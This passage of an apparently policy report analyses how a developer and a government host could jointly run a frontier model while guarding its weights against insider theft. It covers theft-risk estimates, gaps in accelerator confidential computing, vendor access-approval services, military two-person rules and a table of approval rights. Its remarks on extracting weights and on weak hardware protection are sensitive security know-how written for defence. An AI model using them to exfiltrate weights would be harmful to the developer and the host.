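Recruitment or deception can also connect the two sides. A foreign intelligence service that has recruited an engineer will look for a host administrator to recruit as well, and a careless approver is as useful to it as a dishonest one. If a dishonest engineer has a 10% chance of getting the host's approval in either way, the risk from this route alone is 0.06%. The approver therefore has to understand the request, something Microsoft's digital escorts often could not do.

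| Arrangement | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|
| Any of the eleven can act alone | 1.1% |
| One from each side, fully independent | 0.003% |
| The same, with a shared identity system | 0.103% |
| The same, with a separate identity system for each side | 0.004% |
| One from each side, where a dishonest engineer gets approval one time in ten | 0.06% |

NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, suggests rotating the people who approve requests, to make collusion harder. If the system chose at random among five host administrators, an engineer with one accomplice among them would have a one-in-five chance of being assigned that person for any given request. But over twenty requests the accomplice would almost certainly be chosen at least once, so rotation mainly delays collusion and gives others time to notice a pattern.

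### What the hardware would have to do

These figures assume that the host's administrators cannot read the weights from memory. The split only works if the hardware keeps whoever controls the machines out of the processor, the accelerators and the links between them. The hardware also has to prove to the developer which program is running before it receives the key, and block any program that doesn't have both signatures. It has to withstand physical attack too, because the host's staff are in the building at night without the developer.

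Current accelerators do part of this by encrypting data on its way in and out and using an access rule to keep unauthorised programs from reading the weights, which are unencrypted in the accelerators' memory. Encrypting that memory too would slow every calculation, according to *CloakLM*.

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to enforce such rules itself, even when someone has taken over the rest of the server. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still depends on a sealed environment in the server's main processor to do this. They also find that current systems cannot stop an attacker from extracting the weights through a sequence of individually permitted operations.

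NVIDIA has since introduced a newer generation, Rubin, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack of accelerators. That would help with models too large for one server, but it doesn't show that the hardware resists physical attack.

Physical access is the biggest gap. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, chip makers have traded resistance to physical attacks for speed. The hardware's signed proof therefore doesn't establish that the machine is in a safe place. Somebody has to judge that separately, and in a government facility the place belongs to the host.

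The split can therefore protect the developer from a dishonest administrator, but not from the host as an institution. An intelligence agency with its own hardware laboratory could probably extract the weights. Requiring a person from each side to be present whenever anyone opens a server would make secret extraction harder, but couldn't stop a government willing to break the agreement openly.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the calculations inside one casing. It could replace a sealed environment built from dozens of components, any one of which might expose the weights. The complete device is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to tampering by states would by itself take 18 months to four years.

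Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that only one component of NVIDIA's system had public source code, and that how some of the others worked had to be inferred. A hidden flaw in the chips would be a shared weakness, like the identity system, but neither side could remove it by replacing the chips with its own.

### Customer approval in commercial clouds

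Commercial suppliers already let customers decide when a vendor's staff may enter a system. The closest precedent is the service described in Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026), which covers database machines that Oracle operates, some of them in customers' own data centres. Oracle's staff have no accounts on the machines by default. When they need to fix something, they request a particular level of access, and the customer approves or rejects the request.

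Once access is approved, the service creates a temporary account for each named person, limited to the commands the job requires. It records every command and keystroke, usually within 30 seconds, and deletes the account when its time runs out. The customer can end the session early, which cuts the connection and stops any programs the engineer started.

A host could use the same method for a developer's engineers, but Oracle's description shows weaknesses in it. The highest level of access lets an engineer read every file outside the customer's virtual machines and block the export of the audit logs, leaving Oracle's own records as the backup. The controls don't cover Oracle's automated tools. If the approval software fails in a customer's data centre, Oracle's staff have to go there and repair the machine under escort.

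Microsoft offers a similar approval service, Customer Lockbox, which covers OpenAI's models on its commercial cloud. When a Microsoft engineer needs to see a customer's data, the service asks the customer for approval, and the request expires after four days without an answer. In the version for Microsoft's office software, a Microsoft manager approves the request before the customer sees it. Microsoft's engineers have no permanent administrator rights over these services, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*.

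Customer Lockbox does not cover emergencies, legal demands for data, or accidental exposure during other work, according to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). A host that adopted the same exceptions would have to trust the vendor's definition of an emergency.

Google Cloud provides more proof of who agreed to what by putting a cryptographic signature on access requests, and customers can supply the signing key themselves. Google Cloud's *Access Approval documentation* also describes a feature that attaches a reason to each request for an encryption key that a customer keeps outside Google.

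All these services restrict the vendor but not the customer, and a split operation has to restrict both. A developer also needs a way to stop the host's administrators from copying its weights, while a database supplier has less reason to worry about copying.

### Two-person rules for government keys

Governments have long used two-person rules for the keys that encrypt their secret communications. The U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020) requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever Top Secret keys are handled. They must stay in sight of each other, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect procedure. Both sign for the keys, and any breach of the rule must be reported, even if nothing goes missing.

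*Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, describes a physical version of this division, in which a safe has two combination locks and no one may know both combinations. A developer's engineer could fit into such a system fairly easily, because the Army already issues keys to cleared contractors who are American citizens.

The Army allows exceptions to its rule, even though it depends on the rule more than any other organisation does. A unit with fewer than three fully trained key managers may use a cleared person who hasn't finished the training as the second person, as long as that person has no login on the key system. Commanders may also modify the rule in combat zones.

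If someone steals one of these keys, the Army can replace it, and the stolen key won't decrypt new messages, but nobody can disable stolen model weights. The Army's two people also normally have the same commander, who can settle an argument in minutes. A developer's engineer and a government administrator have no common boss, which makes collusion less likely but also means that nobody can order them to agree.

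### Contractor-run nuclear laboratories

The American nuclear weapons laboratories show that a government and outside organisations can share the running of a secret facility for decades. At Los Alamos, the government owns the site and equipment, and federal officials in a field office oversee the contractor that runs the laboratory.

This arrangement has survived changes of contractor. When Triad took over Los Alamos in 2018, most of the staff stayed and got a new employer. A host could write a similar clause to keep the people who run its model servers, so that a dispute with the company wouldn't leave the servers unstaffed. Integrators might accept that, but a developer probably wouldn't, because the engineers would take their knowledge of its models to the next employer, perhaps a competitor.

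The laboratories are a precedent for separating ownership from operation, but not for requiring both sides to approve an action. The contractor's staff do nearly all the work. The government also owns the weapons secrets they work with, whereas an AI developer owns the model's weights and can withhold the next version.

### Slower repairs and deadlock

Split operation needs an approver from each side at all hours, which takes about ten people. The example facility's eleven would barely be enough, and each side also needs cleared replacements ready for anyone who leaves.

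Repairs would take longer even with full staffing. If each side's approver answers within 15 minutes 95% of the time, both do so only about 90% of the time, and about one urgent repair in ten has to wait longer. Oracle applies the same 15-minute threshold to its own service. A customer who responds more slowly risks an outage, which may not count against Oracle's availability figures. Customers who can't respond that fast can approve some kinds of access in advance.

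Faults inside the sealed region are also harder to diagnose. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that the protected mode disables detailed tracing tools because the tools could leak the memory's contents. *AI Security Priorities* lists uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside the region as an obstacle to wider use.

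The slowdown can be small. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential-computing company, ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight Blackwell accelerators. A well-configured system answered queries 1–3% more slowly in protected mode, while standard serving software with poor settings lost 30–40% of its speed. Training slowed by 10–13%, which matters to a host that wants to fine-tune a model on its own data. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection keeps attackers out.

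Deadlock is a more serious problem. If Anthropic had held part of the key to Claude in February 2026, and every restart had needed both parts, it could have shut the model down at the next restart by withholding its part. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having roughly that power when it did not, and would be unlikely to agree to a system that gave Anthropic that power. In its guidance on two-person approval, NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response.

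The host can block the developer too. If someone finds a flaw in the serving software that exposes the weights, the developer will want to install a fix at once, but the host may refuse to change a working system in the middle of an operation.

### What to split without giving the developer a veto

The two sides can avoid most of this by requiring joint approval only when a refusal would leave the current service running. The host can then operate, stop and restore anything both sides have already approved.

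| Action | Whose approval | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the weights to another machine or site | Both | The current installation keeps running |
| Changing who may decrypt the weights | Both | The existing rules stay in force |
| Deleting logs | Both | The host needs more storage |
| Installing a new version | Both | The host keeps the old version |
| Restarting or stopping the model | Host alone | Does not arise |
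| Returning to an earlier approved version | Host alone | Does not arise |
| Switching the filters to a setting both approved earlier | Host alone | Does not arise |
| Changing the filters in a way nobody approved earlier | Both | The host cannot make the change |
| Installing a new emergency repair | Both, unless there is emergency access | The host can only restart, stop or go back |

The host's powers are real only if the developer's device keeps releasing its part of the key for approved versions, even if the contract ends or the developer objects. The host should test this by restarting the system while the developer's staff are out of the building.

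Control over filters is harder to divide. The two sides can agree in advance on a stricter setting for ordinary work and a looser one for emergencies, and let the host switch between them while the system records each change for the developer's cleared staff. This would deal with a filter that blocks legitimate queries by mistake, but it wouldn't help if the host wants a use that the developer refuses to allow under any setting. Joint control over that change would give the developer a veto, which the Pentagon has already said it won't accept from a supplier.

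Emergency repairs need a procedure that works when the developer's staff are absent or unwilling. A third organisation, such as another government agency, could keep a copy of the developer's part of the key and the means to sign a repair in a sealed container. It would release them only to a named host official, and both sides' security officers would learn of any release immediately. If three people at that organisation could reach the container, each with the usual 0.1% chance of dishonesty, the extra yearly risk would be about 0.3% × 0.5%, or 0.0015%.

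The host could misuse this route, because anyone who can change the software inside the sealed region can make it copy the weights. A physical limit on outgoing data would help, and Thiergart and colleagues recommend one. A connection capped at one megabit per second would take about 93 days to transmit a one-terabyte model, but it could carry 200,000 six-kilobyte answers a day using a ninth of its capacity. The cap works without anyone's approval during an operation, but it would not stop someone from copying the weights onto a plugged-in drive.

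Emergency access would let the government overrule the developer whenever two government organisations agreed to. The developer would give up less than it seems, since current hardware can't protect its weights from a determined host. The weights would still be protected against a lone thief on either side, and the host could still repair the system during a dispute.
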